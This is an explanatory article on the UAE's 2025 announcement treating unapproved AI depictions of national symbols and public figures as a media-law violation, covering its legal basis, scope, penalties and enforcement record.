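# The UAE's 2025 ban on unapproved AI depictions of national symbols and public figures

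## What did the UAE Media Council announce in September 2025, and what prompted it?

On 25 September 2025 the UAE Media Council ("the Council"), then the federal media regulator of the United Arab Emirates, announced that using artificial intelligence (AI) to depict national symbols or public figures without prior official approval violates the country's media content standards. It did so in a press statement of three short paragraphs ("the 2025 statement"). The Council issued no new law with the statement and presented the conduct as already prohibited under existing rules. Many news outlets nevertheless reported a ban, and some connected it to an AI-generated picture of a social media user posing with Sheikh Zayed bin Sultan Al Nahyan, the country's late founding president. A new body, the National Media Authority ("the Authority"), took over the Council's powers on 1 January 2026 and repeated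 the warning on 29 September 2026.

### The Council and its rules

Federal Decree-Law No. 57 established the Council in 2022. A federal decree-law is legislation that the president issues with the Cabinet's approval. Federal Decree-Law No. 55 of 2023 ("the Media Law"), in force since 1 December 2023, governs the media sector and gave the Council regulatory powers over it.

Two Cabinet resolutions implement the Media Law. Cabinet Resolution No. 68 of 2024 ("the Executive Regulation") fills in its details. Cabinet Resolution No. 42 of 2025 ("the Penalties Resolution") lists violations, mostly in a table that sets a fine in dirhams for each. The full title of the UAE Government's *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Administrative Violations and Penalties* (2025) refers to acts that breach the Media Law or the Executive Regulation, so a fine under the Penalties Resolution requires a breach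 of one of them.

The "media content standards" that the Council invoked are a list of duties and prohibitions in the Media Law and the Executive Regulation. According to The National's *UAE social media laws* (2026), they require respect for religious beliefs, the state's symbols and institutions, and national identity, among other things.

### The wording of the statement

WAM, the state news agency, distributed the statement in English, and the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad printed it as *UAE Media Council warns against misuse of AI in harmful content* (2025). Emarat Al Youm published the Arabic text the same day as *"الإمارات للإعلام" يحذر من استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في تمثيل الرموز الوطنية* (2025), which translates roughly as "UAE Media Council warns against using AI to depict national symbols without official permission".

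The first paragraph contains the rule. Anyone who uses AI "or other modern tools" to depict a national symbol or a public figure without first obtaining official approval commits what Aletihad's English text calls "a clear legal violation of media content standards". The Council did not require that the picture deceive anyone or that it insult or injure the person shown. Read literally, the rule covers a flattering portrait with a visible "made with AI" label as well as a forged speech.

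The approval must also be official. The Council did not mention the consent of the person depicted, so a minister's private agreement to appear in an AI-made video may not be enough. The Council also did not say which office grants approval or how to apply for it, and it did not define "national symbols" or "public figures".

In the second paragraph, the Council addressed harmful uses of AI: misinformation, hate speech and defamation, as well as attacks on a person's dignity or reputation or on "societal values and principles". These uses are violations because of their content or effect, regardless of approval. The Council said they fall under the "Media Violations Regulation" and carry fines and administrative penalties, which a regulator imposes without a criminal trial. None of the three instruments described above has exactly that name, but the description fits the Penalties Resolution.

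The reference to penalties appears only in this second paragraph, and the Council stated no sanction for an unapproved but harmless depiction. One may still apply, because the Council called such a depiction a breach of the content standards, and the Penalties Resolution punishes breaches of the texts that contain those standards.

In the third paragraph, the Council called on all social media users, media institutions and content creators to follow the laws and approved standards and to uphold "professional and ethical responsibility".

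The Arabic and English texts match closely, with a few differences of shade:

- Where the English has "other modern tools", the Arabic in Emarat Al Youm has "any of the modern technical means". Both go beyond AI. A creator could not escape the sentence by showing that an image came from ordinary editing software. Taken at full stretch the phrase would include a digital camera, though the Council can hardly have meant to forbid press photographs of ministers.
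- The English calls unapproved depiction a "violation" and harmful use an "offence". The Arabic uses the same noun, *mukhalafa*, for both. An English reader may take the second word for a step up to criminal law, and the Arabic gives no ground for that.
- The violation is "clear" in English and *sariha* in Arabic, which can also mean "explicit" or "express". That is a stronger claim, because it suggests that the standards spell the rule out, and the published standards do not mention AI.
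- The English speaks of inciting hate speech, the Arabic of broadcasting it, which is the wider term.

### A new ban or a reminder?

News outlets differed on whether the Council had issued a new ban or restated an existing one, and some articles described it both ways. Despite its title, *UAE Bans AI-Generated Images of National Public Figures and Symbols*, from the Pakistani site ProPakistani, opens by saying the Council was "reiterating" that such images are illegal, and later calls the announcement a "reminder". Mishra's *UAE Bans The Misuse Of AI For National Symbols & Public Figures!*, on the lifestyle site Curly Tales, likewise says the Council had "reaffirmed" the prohibition. The Pakistani channel Samaa TV reported that the Council had "officially banned" the practice, then described the authorities as reaffirming rules. Only Kashmir English's *UAE bans using AI on public figures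 without permission* more consistently presented the measure as new, saying authorities had moved "to introduce rules".

Outlets closer to the Council were more restrained. Dubai Eye, a Dubai radio station, called the statement a "strong reminder" in *UAE Media Council issues firm warning against AI misuse*. The regional business outlet Arabian Business called it a "strong warning" in *UAE warns social media users and creators against AI misuse*. Gulf News put "warning" in its print headline the next day, and in the report, *Warning against using AI to spread misinformation*, Rasheed (2025) wrote that the Council had "stressed" the point.

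The wording favours the second group, because it reads like a description of what the Council believed the law already was. The Council "affirmed" that the conduct "constitutes" a violation, in the present tense. It gave no start date or adjustment period and cited no new decree or resolution. For penalties, it pointed to a regulation that it treated as already in force.

The Council's announcement took the form of a reminder, but it is unclear whether the rule already existed, because the Council cited no article that requires prior approval for AI images. For anyone who had never heard of such a requirement, the practical effect on 25 September was a ban.

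ProPakistani also described the rule slightly more broadly than the Council did. It referred to "creating or sharing" AI images, while the Council referred to using AI to depict national symbols or public figures. The Council's first paragraph does not clearly cover someone who only forwards an image that another person generated.

### The picture with Sheikh Zayed

One explanation for the timing, reported by ProPakistani, is that the reminder followed a controversy over an AI-generated image, posted on social media, of a user posing with Sheikh Zayed. ProPakistani said other people called the act "inappropriate" and "disrespectful". Samaa TV gave the same account but used the words "distasteful" and "unnecessary", as did Kashmir English.

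Sheikh Zayed, the ruler of Abu Dhabi, became the UAE's first president when the federation formed in 1971 and held the office until his death in 2004. The current president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is his son. Officials call Sheikh Zayed the Founding Father, and his likeness is more prominent in public life than most political portraits are elsewhere. In November 2025, for example, Dubai's government put a large artwork honouring him and another founder, Sheikh Rashid bin Saeed Al Maktoum, on the façade of a landmark in the city's financial district, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Brand Dubai and DIFC unveil large-scale artwork*.

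The authorities' protectiveness of his likeness became clearer a year later, when *Eid Al Etihad* (Ata, 2026) reported Interior Ministry guidelines for the many motorists who decorate their cars with his picture for the national day on 2 December. The ministry prohibited images generated or modified with AI, as well as alterations that affect his appearance, identity or stature. It also asked drivers to avoid artistic effects unsuited to his standing and required prints to keep the photograph's original dimensions and clarity. Given these rules, a souvenir picture with a man who died in 2004 can seem disrespectful to a national symbol, even if the user meant it as a tribute.

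It is plausible that the picture prompted the statement, but the evidence is thin. The Council mentioned no incident. Emarat Al Youm, Aletihad and Dubai Eye, all based in the UAE, reported the statement without mentioning the picture, as did Mishra's article of 26 September. The three outlets that reported the picture are outside the country, and none named the user, the platform or the date of the post.

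The three reports are probably not independent either. All three cite "Article 1(17)" of the Media Law as the source of the duty to respect national symbols, although the content standards are in Article 17. The shared error suggests a common source, which none of them identified. ProPakistani says only that the statement "follows" the controversy, while Samaa TV and Kashmir English say the criticism prompted it.

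The content of the statement gives the story some support. A picture of oneself with a dead president spreads no hatred and defames nobody, and most viewers would know it was fake. The Council's second paragraph would be hard to apply to it, unless perhaps it counted as an attack on societal values. The first paragraph fits it exactly, because it covers any such depiction made without approval. But the picture doesn't explain why most of the statement concerns misinformation, hate speech and defamation.

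### An earlier appeal

The government had been concerned with those other subjects for months. On 16 March 2025 the National Media Office, a separate federal body, warned social media users against content that disrespects national symbols, public figures or friendly nations, as reported in Khaleej Times' *UAE's NMO warns of legal action* (2025). The office said that misleading information, hate speech and defamation break the law, even when only implied. It promised strict legal action and encouraged people to report offensive posts. It also reminded users of an official model for Emirati conduct online, which includes embodying the wisdom and ethics of Sheikh Zayed.

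The March appeal and the September text both mention national symbols and public figures together, along with misinformation, hate speech and defamation. Because the appeal came six months earlier, the picture of Sheikh Zayed cannot account for the whole September message, though it may have influenced the timing.

In September the Council did add a mention of AI, which is absent from the March appeal as Khaleej Times reported it. It also changed the test from disrespect to approval. Under the March appeal, a user who had posted a picture out of admiration could have argued that it showed no disrespect. The first paragraph of the September announcement rules out that argument because approval is its only test.

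### From the Council to the Authority

On 30 September 2025, five days after the Council's statement, the president issued the UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (11) of 2025* (2025), which abolished the Council. The decree merged the Council, the National Media Office and WAM into the Authority with effect from 1 January 2026. This combined the bodies behind the March appeal and the September statement with the agency that had distributed both texts to the press. The decree concerns the organisation of government and does not mention AI.

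The change of regulator made little difference to the content rules. Article 13 of the decree gives the Authority all the Council's powers under the Media Law. Article 16 keeps the Council's resolutions and regulations in force, where they do not conflict with the decree, until new ones replace them. The Authority is also responsible for setting media content standards in coordination with other authorities, so it could write an explicit rule on AI.

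On 29 September 2026 the Authority issued its own warning in a post on X. Its wording, in Emarat Al Youm's *«الوطنية للإعلام» تحذر من توليد صور أو مقاطع لرموز وطنية* (2026), is close to the Council's but more concrete. The Council referred to "depicting" symbols and figures, while the Authority referred to generating images or video clips that include them. The new wording no longer suggests audio, such as a cloned voice, which "depicting" could have covered. The Authority kept the phrase about other modern technical means and the condition of prior official approval.

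The Authority also gave more detail about the basis for its warning. Ata (2026), in *Using AI to create images of public figures?*, reported that the Authority issued it in line with content rules "currently in force", which require respect for the system of government, national symbols, institutions and national identity, and prohibit false or misleading material. A year after the Council's statement, its successor still relied on general standards of respect and truthfulness and presented the approval requirement as a consequence of them.

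## Which law makes such an image illegal, and whom does it bind?

No published provision bans AI depictions in the terms the Council used. Neither the Media Law, the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (55) of 2023 Concerning Media Regulation* (2023), nor the Executive Regulation mentions AI. Both contain standards that would cover many insulting or deceptive AI images, but neither requires anyone to get official approval before depicting a public figure. "Clear legal violation" was therefore an overstatement, even if the Council had a defensible reading of broader rules in mind.

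### The content standards

Article 17 of the Media Law sets fifteen standards, and a sixteenth clause allows the Executive Regulation to add others. The Executive Regulation, the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (68) of 2024 Regarding the Executive Regulation* (2024), adds five in its Article 28. The total of twenty matches the number the Council announced in May 2025, according to Gulf Today's *UAE reveals 20 binding standards for media content* (2025). This suggests that the Council had no unpublished standard on its list four months before the statement.

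The best support for the Council is Article 17(2), which requires respect for the state's "governance system, its symbols and institutions". According to Gulf Today, the Council's May announcement changed "its symbols" to "national symbols", a phrase used again in September. An AI video of a ruler behaving foolishly would breach this duty of respect on almost any reading, but a dignified portrait would breach it only if making the portrait without permission were itself disrespectful.

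Article 17(5), on cultural heritage and national identity, has the same limit. It could apply to an AI image that ridicules Emirati dress or rewrites the history of the country's founding, but probably not to a tribute.

Article 17(10) covers "everything related to the private lives of individuals". It might apply to a fabricated scene of an actor at home, but it would not apply to a picture of a minister opening a bridge, because that is public life. The person depicted can also normally waive their privacy, whereas the Council wanted approval to come from an official body.

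Article 17 also prohibits false news, forged papers and papers wrongly attributed to someone (clause 13), and rumours and misleading news (clause 15). Both clauses fit a fake speech by a minister. Clause 13 applies less clearly to a still image, because it lists news and papers, while the preceding clause, on public morals, expressly lists pictures and drawings. A regulator could argue that a realistic picture of a meeting that never took place is still false news. Neither clause easily covers an image with a visible "made with AI" label, because such an image misleads few people.

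The five additions in Article 28 give the Council very little support for the ban, because they concern the glorification of hostile groups, the choice of guests on programmes, respect for Emirati culture in advertisements, age ratings and children's rights.

Article 33 of the Executive Regulation, on advertising, comes closer to the subject. It bars "forged, imitated, or unlawfully used signs, signals, or images", which describes a deepfake endorsement quite well. It also requires advertisers to follow the conditions for using the flag, symbols, emblem and national anthem, but does not list those conditions. This wording is older than image generators. The National Media Council's *Advertising Guide*, which an earlier federal regulator issued under the press law of 1980, has almost the same clauses on fake images and on the flag, emblem and anthem. Their drafters probably had counterfeit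 logos and doctored photographs in mind.

In the same article, the Cabinet explicitly requires advance approval from the relevant authority for advertisements in five areas: real estate, medical products and services, financial services, education and food. The Council may add other kinds of advertisement. Portraits of public figures are not on the list, and even if the Council added them, the requirement would apply only to advertising.

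### Where the approval requirement could come from

The ban most likely comes from the Council's own interpretation of "respect". The Authority's 2026 warning supports this reading because it relies on the existing standards. Lawyers in the country expect this kind of reasoning. In Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates*, an interview about deepfakes, the firm's lawyer Samir Safar-Aly explains that existing laws need to be interpreted in light of any technology that has no dedicated legal framework.

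There is a reasonable case for the interpretation. Image generators let anyone put a ruler's face into any scene, and a picture will usually have spread before a regulator can judge whether it is respectful. Respecting a state symbol could also include asking permission before depicting it. But this turns a duty about content into a duty about procedure, so someone who makes a fully respectful image can still violate it by not getting approval first. The interpretation also covers only half of the rule. Rulers and the flag are plausibly "symbols", but most public figures are neither symbols nor institutions of the state, and Article 17 contains no general duty to respect them.

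The Media Law also does not let the regulator add standards on its own. The official English text assigns that power to the Executive Regulation, which the Cabinet issues on a proposal from the Media Council's chairman. *Media Law and Advertising Standards in the UAE* (2025), by the law firm Al Tamimi & Company, instead paraphrases the sixteenth clause as a duty to follow further requirements "issued by the Media Council". If that paraphrase were correct, the 2025 statement might itself have created a binding standard.

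A second possibility is the permit system, which does require official approval before publication. Article 18 of the Media Law provides for permits to print, circulate and publish media content. Under Article 29 of the Executive Regulation, the applicant attaches a copy of the content, so an official sees it before it is published. The regulator has fifteen working days to decide, and under Article 11 an application counts as rejected if the regulator doesn't respond in that time. Publishing content without such a permit is a separate violation in the schedule to the Penalties Resolution, as published by the UAE government.

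The permit system is too broad to explain the 2025 statement, though. Read literally, it applies to every published picture, whoever it shows and however it was made, so the Council would have had no reason to single out AI. In practice the system seems looser. Al Tamimi & Company advise that a licensed business needs no approval for daily updates of the same nature and scope as the content the Council first reviewed, but does need separate approval for a different kind of content. A magazine that began to publish AI portraits of rulers might therefore need separate approval. The Council also described unapproved depiction as a breach of content standards, which is a different violation from publishing without a permit.

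Separate rules on state symbols do contain express approval requirements:

- The UAE government's *Federal Law No. (7) of 1972* (1972) allows commercial or advertising use of the national emblem only with the president's permission.
- In Dubai, a 2025 law prohibits any use of the emirate's emblems without prior permission, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues law on emblems of Emirate of Dubai*.
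- Under the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution of 2020 Regarding the Approval of the Emirates Brand* (2020), the Government Media Office, a federal communications body, approves use of the country's brand logo.
- The UAE government's *Federal Law No. (2) of 1971 Concerning the Union Flag* (1971) leaves the conditions for printing and using the flag to a Cabinet resolution.

These rules could justify requiring approval for some AI images that contain an emblem or logo, but they don't cover faces. They also weaken the Council's position a little, because they show that Emirati lawmakers know how to require permission explicitly.

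The closest published rule on images of leaders is in the UAE government's *United Arab Emirates Flag and Official Portraits Guidelines*. It tells readers to use only official portraits, to request permission in advance from the Government Media Office for "custom portraits", and not to manipulate the images in any way. An AI portrait could easily be described as a custom portrait, but the chapter covers pictures that government entities hang on their walls, and the document's subtitle addresses it to federal entities and embassies. The opening page extends the standards to "all individuals" but does not explain how a rule about frames and reception areas would apply to a social media post. The text is also old, and names the previous president, Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan, as head of state. The Sharjah Government Media Bureau's *Guidelines for Official Photo Placement* similarly forbid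 editing official photographs of the rulers, and contain no approval procedure.

The requirement might also come from an unpublished decision. Article 27(2) of the Media Law lets the chairman issue resolutions to implement the law, but neither the Council nor the Authority has cited one for this requirement.

Whatever its source, the approval requirement seems to have no published procedure. There is no known application form, fee, deadline or responsible office for AI depictions, and the nearest substitute is the Government Media Office's contact address for custom portraits. Someone seeking approval might try that office, the Authority or the media regulator of their own emirate. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins wrote in January 2024 that the division of licensing work between federal and local bodies was "not explicitly clear" and hoped that the Executive Regulation would settle it, but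 many of the regulation's licensing articles still refer to the Council or the local body "as applicable".

### Who has to comply

Article 17 binds "everyone who practises an activity or profession in the field of media", which the law defines much more broadly than journalism and broadcasting. Under Article 8, a media activity is any activity related to producing, distributing or publishing media content and making it available to the public, "for or without compensation". Media content includes artistic and social material as well as news. The channels include websites, electronic communication platforms and "any modern or future technology" that may become part of the media sector. That last phrase is the closest the Media Law comes to addressing AI, and it concerns how an image is published rather than how it was made.

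An unpaid post on a public account therefore fits the definition. The law also binds people who never applied for a permit, because Article 12(6) makes whoever is responsible for a digital media activity answerable for its published content "whether the activity is permitted or not permitted". It also applies in the free zones, which are business districts with their own licensing bodies.

The law can also be read more narrowly. To "practise" an activity suggests doing it regularly or professionally, and a retired teacher who shares one picture does not obviously practise media. The law does not specify how much posting counts as practising. The Council clearly preferred the wider reading, since it addressed all social media users.

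In two cases from August 2026, the Authority applied the standards to individuals. According to The National's *UAE takes action against resident for offensive statements about Emirati women* (2026), the authorities acted against a woman who had said that she could not find suitable Emirati women for a photo shoot and wanted international models. The other case concerned two people and a livestream, and led to the suspension of an advertiser's permit, according to Ata's *Advertiser permit suspended for three months over offensive online content* (2026). Because both cases have a commercial side, neither clearly shows that an ordinary user with no business interest is "practising" media.

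The law applies to people and organisations that practise media activities "within the State", so on a plain reading it does not cover a user who posts from Karachi. When content from a foreign outlet without a UAE licence reaches the country, Article 32 of the Executive Regulation allows the regulator to contact its foreign counterpart, start legal proceedings or block the signal. The definitions of "media" and "media content" exclude anything with the character of private correspondence.

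### What counts as a symbol or a public figure?

The Media Law and the Executive Regulation define neither "national symbols" nor "public figures", but other rules offer clues about the first term. Chambers' *The Sovereign Digital Frontier* says that Article 25 of the Cybercrime Law lists the country's founding leaders, flag, currency and anthem, followed by "any national symbols". Sheikh Zayed, as a founding leader, therefore very probably counts, but the open-ended final phrase leaves it unclear what else does. Officials can interpret the term broadly. The news site Nukta reported that the authorities summoned a flower shop for advertising Valentine's bouquets stuffed with banknotes, which they said disrespected the currency's symbolic value. The official who described that case also warned against mocking use of the kandura, the traditional Emirati robe.

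The term "public figures" is harder to interpret. The 2002 copyright law allowed people to publish photographs of "official or public characters" and, as a separate item, of national or international celebrities, as quoted in Al Tamimi & Company's *A Picture is Worth…?*. That separation gives some support to reading "public figures" as officials and leaders but not film stars. But it comes from a different law, since repealed, and in everyday English the term includes celebrities such as famous footballers.

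The objection is that people cannot know what the rule forbids. Someone who accepts the Council's authority may still not know whether a singer is a public figure, whether a falcon is a national symbol, or where to apply for approval. This uncertainty matters more here than under an ordinary duty to be respectful, because users can often judge whether a picture is insulting but cannot guess whether an office would have approved it. Cautious people will therefore avoid lawful images as well.

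Emirati officials have not answered the objection directly. The best reply from local lawyers is that the framework provides "clear expectations", as Al Tamimi & Company wrote less than three months after the statement. They advise businesses to review their content policies, train staff and stay in contact with the Council. The warnings arguably also reduce the uncertainty, because anyone who has read them knows more about how the regulator interprets the standards than they could learn from the word "respect" alone.

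That reply works for companies with lawyers and for obvious cases, such as an unapproved AI video of the president, which anyone who has read the 2025 statement would expect the regulator to object to. It is much less useful to an individual with a picture of an actor, and contact with the regulator is a poor substitute for a definition. Al Tamimi & Company were also defending the framework as a whole, in an article that does not discuss AI or the approval requirement.

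### Five cases

A respectful AI portrait of a ruler on a public social media account counts as media content under the law, even if nobody earns money from it. No clause prohibits a respectful and honestly labelled picture, so whether the portrait is illegal depends on the Council's interpretation. A user in the UAE should still expect the regulator to treat the post as a breach. The case against the portrait is stronger if it promotes a shop, because Article 33 then also applies.

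If the same user sends the portrait to a friend in a private message, the approval requirement fairly clearly does not apply. The law's definition of media content excludes private correspondence, so the content standards do not cover the message, and neither does an approval requirement based on them. The 2025 statement contains no such exception, but a press statement cannot widen the law it interprets. The law does not say how large a group chat can grow before it stops being private. Criminal offences in other laws may still apply to private messages.

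A satirical cartoon made with AI has little protection. The Media Law has no exception for satire, and its definition of publications includes drawings. A cartoon that mocks a ruler would probably breach Article 17(2) even if an artist drew it by hand. This is an inference, because the law does not define the respect it requires, and gentle humour might satisfy the requirement. The falsehood clauses are a weak basis for legal action, since people rarely mistake a cartoon for a news photograph.

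The Media Law has no exception for news reporting either, even when a newspaper reproduces a deepfake of a minister to expose it. By contrast, the UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. 38 of 2021 on Copyright and Neighboring Rights* (2021) expressly permits short quotations for "criticism, discussion or information". The better reading of Article 17(13) is that it does not cover a report that identifies a fake as a fake, because such a report is true and misleads nobody, although on the most literal reading the newspaper circulates false material. The approval requirement should not apply, because the newspaper did not use AI to depict anyone, and the 2026 wording about "generating" images makes that clearer. These conclusions are inferences from the purpose of the standards, so an editor might sensibly stamp "fake" across the picture.

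The text is least clear about an AI image of a footballer or actor. Article 17(2) hardly applies, and a picture of a striker scoring a goal reveals nothing private. If the image falsely shows the player endorsing a drink, Article 33 prohibits the advertisement whether or not the player is a "public figure". Article 45 of the copyright law requires anyone who photographs or records a person by agreement to get that person's permission before publishing. The article no longer has an exception for celebrities, but it covers photographs and recordings, and a generated image may be neither.

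Whether an ordinary fan picture is covered then depends on the meaning of "public figures", which is undefined. If the term includes athletes and actors, the fan needs official approval. It is hard to say which government office could approve a picture of a foreign footballer, or why it would want to. That is a good reason to read the term as meaning rulers and senior officials, but no published text requires the regulator to do so.

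## What are the penalties, and how has the rule been enforced?

If the regulator treats an unapproved AI image of a ruler as disrespect for a state symbol, whoever posts it faces a fine of AED 50,000 to AED 500,000 (about $13,600 to $136,000). The regulator can double the fine for a repeat within a year and can also cancel the person's permit. There seems to be no public report of such a fine. The known cases under the same media rules concern other kinds of content, and in the two most recent the regulator announced permit suspensions but no fine amounts.

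### The fines

The Arabic texts strengthen the case that the "Media Violations Regulation" in the 2025 statement is the schedule of fines attached to the Penalties Resolution. The statement, as Emarat Al Youm printed it, refers to the *la'iha* (regulation) of media violations. The Arabic title of the resolution, the UAE Cabinet's *قرار مجلس الوزراء رقم (42) لسنة 2025* (2025), refers to the *la'iha* of violations and administrative penalties. Article 24 of the Media Law also directs the Cabinet to issue a regulation with nearly the same name. The prime minister signed the resolution on 16 April 2025, five months before the statement.

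One part of the schedule covers licences, permits and advertising. The other has twenty entries on content standards, and none of them mentions AI or prior approval. To fine someone for an unapproved depiction, the regulator would have to fit it under an existing entry. These are the likeliest candidates, with the fines in dirhams from the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (42) of 2025* (2025):

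| Violation | First degree | Second degree | Third degree | Fourth degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrespecting the system of government, its symbols or institutions | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Disrespecting heritage and national identity | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Undermining society's prevailing values | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Disregarding privacy | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
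| Publishing false news, forged documents or falsely attributed material | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Spreading rumours or misleading information | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |

The columns are degrees of seriousness, so a first offender could receive the fourth-degree fine of AED 500,000. Some summaries wrongly describe them as first to fourth offences, perhaps because the part on licences and permits does have columns for repeat offences. The Cabinet did not define the four degrees, so nobody can work out in advance which degree would apply to a given picture.

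The amounts also show what the Cabinet considered most serious. The fine for a forged speech by a minister starts at AED 10,000 if the regulator treats it only as false material, while the fine for a mocking cartoon of a ruler starts at AED 50,000, even if it deceives nobody. In *A game-enhancer, not a game-changer*, Badr, a lawyer at Bird & Bird who used to work for a media free zone regulator, notes that disrespecting religion carries double the maximum fine for disrespecting the state, and that privacy ranks lower on the list than expected.

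A depiction could also lead to a fine under the part of the schedule on permits and advertising. An AI image that breaks the advertising conditions in Article 33 of the Executive Regulation carries a fine of AED 20,000 for a first offence and AED 50,000 for a second. Someone who provides media content on social media without a permit first gets a written warning, then a fine of AED 20,000, then AED 50,000. These permit penalties apply even to unpaid content, but they are for lacking a permit, not for the depiction itself.

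### Repeat offences and other sanctions

Under Article 3 of the Penalties Resolution, the regulator may double the fine if a person repeats the same violation within one year. The year runs from the date of the earlier violation, not the date of the fine.

Article 23 of the Media Law sets the outer limits and adds other sanctions. The regulator can choose one or more of the following:

- a warning
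- a fine of AED 1,000 to AED 1 million, doubled for a repeat up to a ceiling of AED 2 million
- closure of an establishment or media institution for up to six months, which the regulator can renew, or permanent closure if the institution has no licence
- cancellation of licences, permits and approvals.

If violators do not repair the damage themselves, the regulator can also charge them the cost of repairing it. In the content schedule, only contempt of religion reaches the AED 1 million limit for a single fine. Violators who receive an administrative penalty can still be punished under other laws, including criminal ones.

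### Who decides, and how to object

A permanent Committee for Violations of Media Content Standards decides these cases. Article 4 of the Penalties Resolution placed it within the Council, whose powers have since passed to the Authority. It has three to seven members, all media specialists, and the chairman decides its membership and rules of procedure. When it sets a fine, it must consider how serious the content's media, economic, political and social impact was. These factors favour a private individual with few followers over a celebrity who posts the same picture. They do not expressly include the person's intent or whether the image carried an AI label, though a label could reduce the impact.

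After the committee issues a penalty, the procedure has three steps:

1. The regulator notifies the violator within fifteen days, describing the violation and the time allowed to correct it.
2. The violator has fifteen days from that notice to submit a grievance, with reasons and supporting documents.
3. The regulator has fifteen days from the submission to decide. If it does not answer in that time, the grievance has failed.

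The whole process can therefore take 45 days and end without a written reply. The Penalties Resolution gives the accused no right to be heard before the committee decides, although the chairman's procedural rules might. It also does not specify who within the regulator should hear the grievance. Badr expects emirate-level regulators to need an appeals body independent of the original decision maker, but the Cabinet did not require one. The resolution does not mention an appeal to the courts.

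### An example

Suppose that on 1 March 2026 an influencer with a valid advertiser permit posts an AI image of a ruler without official approval. The image is realistic and unlabelled, and shows the two of them drinking coffee together.

The committee would probably start with the violation of disrespecting the state's symbols. If it placed the violation in the first degree, the fine would be AED 50,000. It might also decide that the picture is false material, which would add AED 10,000 in the first degree if one post can lead to two fines. The Penalties Resolution does not specify whether it can. The committee could also issue only a warning.

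On 1 February 2027 the influencer posts a second image of the same kind. Eleven months have passed, so the regulator may double the AED 50,000 fine to AED 100,000 (about $27,000). If the influencer had waited until April 2027, the doubling rule would not have applied.

The fine for the second picture is less certain if that picture is worse than the first. If the committee puts it in the second degree, where the ordinary fine is AED 100,000, the wording could mean doubling either the earlier fine, which gives AED 100,000, or the second-degree fine, which gives AED 200,000. In the most serious case, where both pictures are in the fourth degree, the influencer would owe AED 500,000 for the first and AED 1 million for the second.

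For an influencer who lives off sponsored posts, losing the permit could cost more than a first-degree fine. The influencer's best defence is that a polite picture of a ruler over coffee isn't disrespectful. That would leave only the missing approval, and the schedule contains no fine for that alone. The influencer would have to make this argument to the same regulator that announced the approval requirement.

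### The enforcement record

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record, in Arabic or English, of a named case, fine or summons over an AI depiction of a national symbol or public figure. A user reportedly posed with Sheikh Zayed in one such picture, but none of the outlets that described it reported a penalty. The UAE has also arrested people over AI-generated war videos, but those were criminal matters.

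This is only weak evidence that the regulator has imposed no penalty. It does not seem to publish a register of decisions, and its announcements usually omit names and amounts. An official could also have phoned a user and asked them to take down a picture without the public finding out.

However, the regulator's own examples support the same conclusion. Nukta's *UAE media official warns of jail, fines over social media violations* lists cases that Jamal Mohammed Al Kaabi, then the Authority's secretary-general, described at a public session. They include a man who filmed himself offering petrol station workers money to recite the Islamic declaration of faith, another who kept filming police officers after repeated warnings, and two people jailed over an invented story about a family killed by Covid-19. Al Kaabi was explaining the limits of online speech to the public, so an AI portrait of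 a ruler would have been an obvious example if a good case had existed.

Al Kaabi also said the authorities had removed about 10,000 TikTok accounts for publishing AI-generated content and videos meant to damage the UAE's image or spread misleading narratives. This is the closest thing to mass enforcement against AI content, but the stated reason was harm to the country's reputation, not a lack of approval. Nukta, which took the figure from a Khaleej Times report, gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether any of the accounts had depicted a public figure.

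Three other cases show how the regulator acts. The first came two weeks before the 2025 statement. According to Aletihad's *UAE Media Council flags, summons advertiser over non-compliant ad* (2025), the Council found a social media account advertising a product with unproven medical claims and no approval from the health authority. It summoned the advertiser and began legal proceedings. The National's *UAE warns against use of AI to depict public figures* (2025) mentioned the case in its report on the statement. This case also involved a missing approval, but here the Executive Regulation explicitly required the approval and a known office could grant it.

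On 3 August 2026 the Authority announced legal action against two people over a livestream. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan reported that the broadcast had breached the standards on heritage and national identity and had offended society's values. The Authority suspended one person's advertiser permit for three months and warned that it would not be lenient with people who chase views at the expense of those values. Neither Al Bayan nor *UAE takes legal action against two over offensive livestream* (Ata, 2026) reported a fine. Under the schedule, fines for breaching those two standards start at AED 25,000 and AED 20,000.

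The woman who had complained about a shortage of suitable Emirati models received the same suspension later that month. Al Amir again reported no fine in *UAE takes legal action against woman over social media post*. Two cases are too few to establish a standard penalty, but an influencer with a permit could reasonably expect a similar one for an AI image that the Authority found offensive.

The legal basis for the suspensions is not entirely clear, because Article 23 lists cancellation of permits but not suspension. The Authority may see suspension as a milder form of cancellation. Article 5 of the Media Law supports that view, since it refers to applicants whose permits an authority has previously "suspended or cancelled". The power to suspend might also come from a separate 2024 decision on advertiser permits by the Council's chairman.

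In both August cases, the regulator objected to what people had said or shown, and neither announcement suggests that prior approval would have made the content acceptable. The regulator has announced the approval requirement twice but has apparently never applied it in public, so a penalty for a respectful but unapproved AI portrait would be its first public test.

### Monitoring with AI

On 20 May 2025, before it warned the public about AI, the Council signed a contract with the Abu Dhabi data analytics company Presight for a Unified Media AI and Analytics Platform (Presight, 2025). Staff had previously inspected and licensed media content by hand. The platform was meant to help them analyse works awaiting release, "such as books, films, artworks, and more", and to combine data from different licensing bodies.

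The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE Media Council partners with Presight to launch smart platform* (2025) describes the platform as a tool for checking content before publication, so it reviews what people submit rather than searching social media for forbidden pictures. Most people who make an AI picture of a ruler do not submit it for review. The platform could in principle process requests for approval of AI depictions, but neither announcement mentions such a service. There is no public account of how well the platform works or of any penalty that resulted from it.

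A different Presight contract comes closer to surveillance. In 2025 the company agreed to give the National Media Office, now part of the Authority, what it called real-time "sentiment intelligence" drawn from billions of pieces of media data a day. That describes tracking opinion and coverage, but the system may not be able to recognise a ruler's face in a generated image or tell whether the image was approved.

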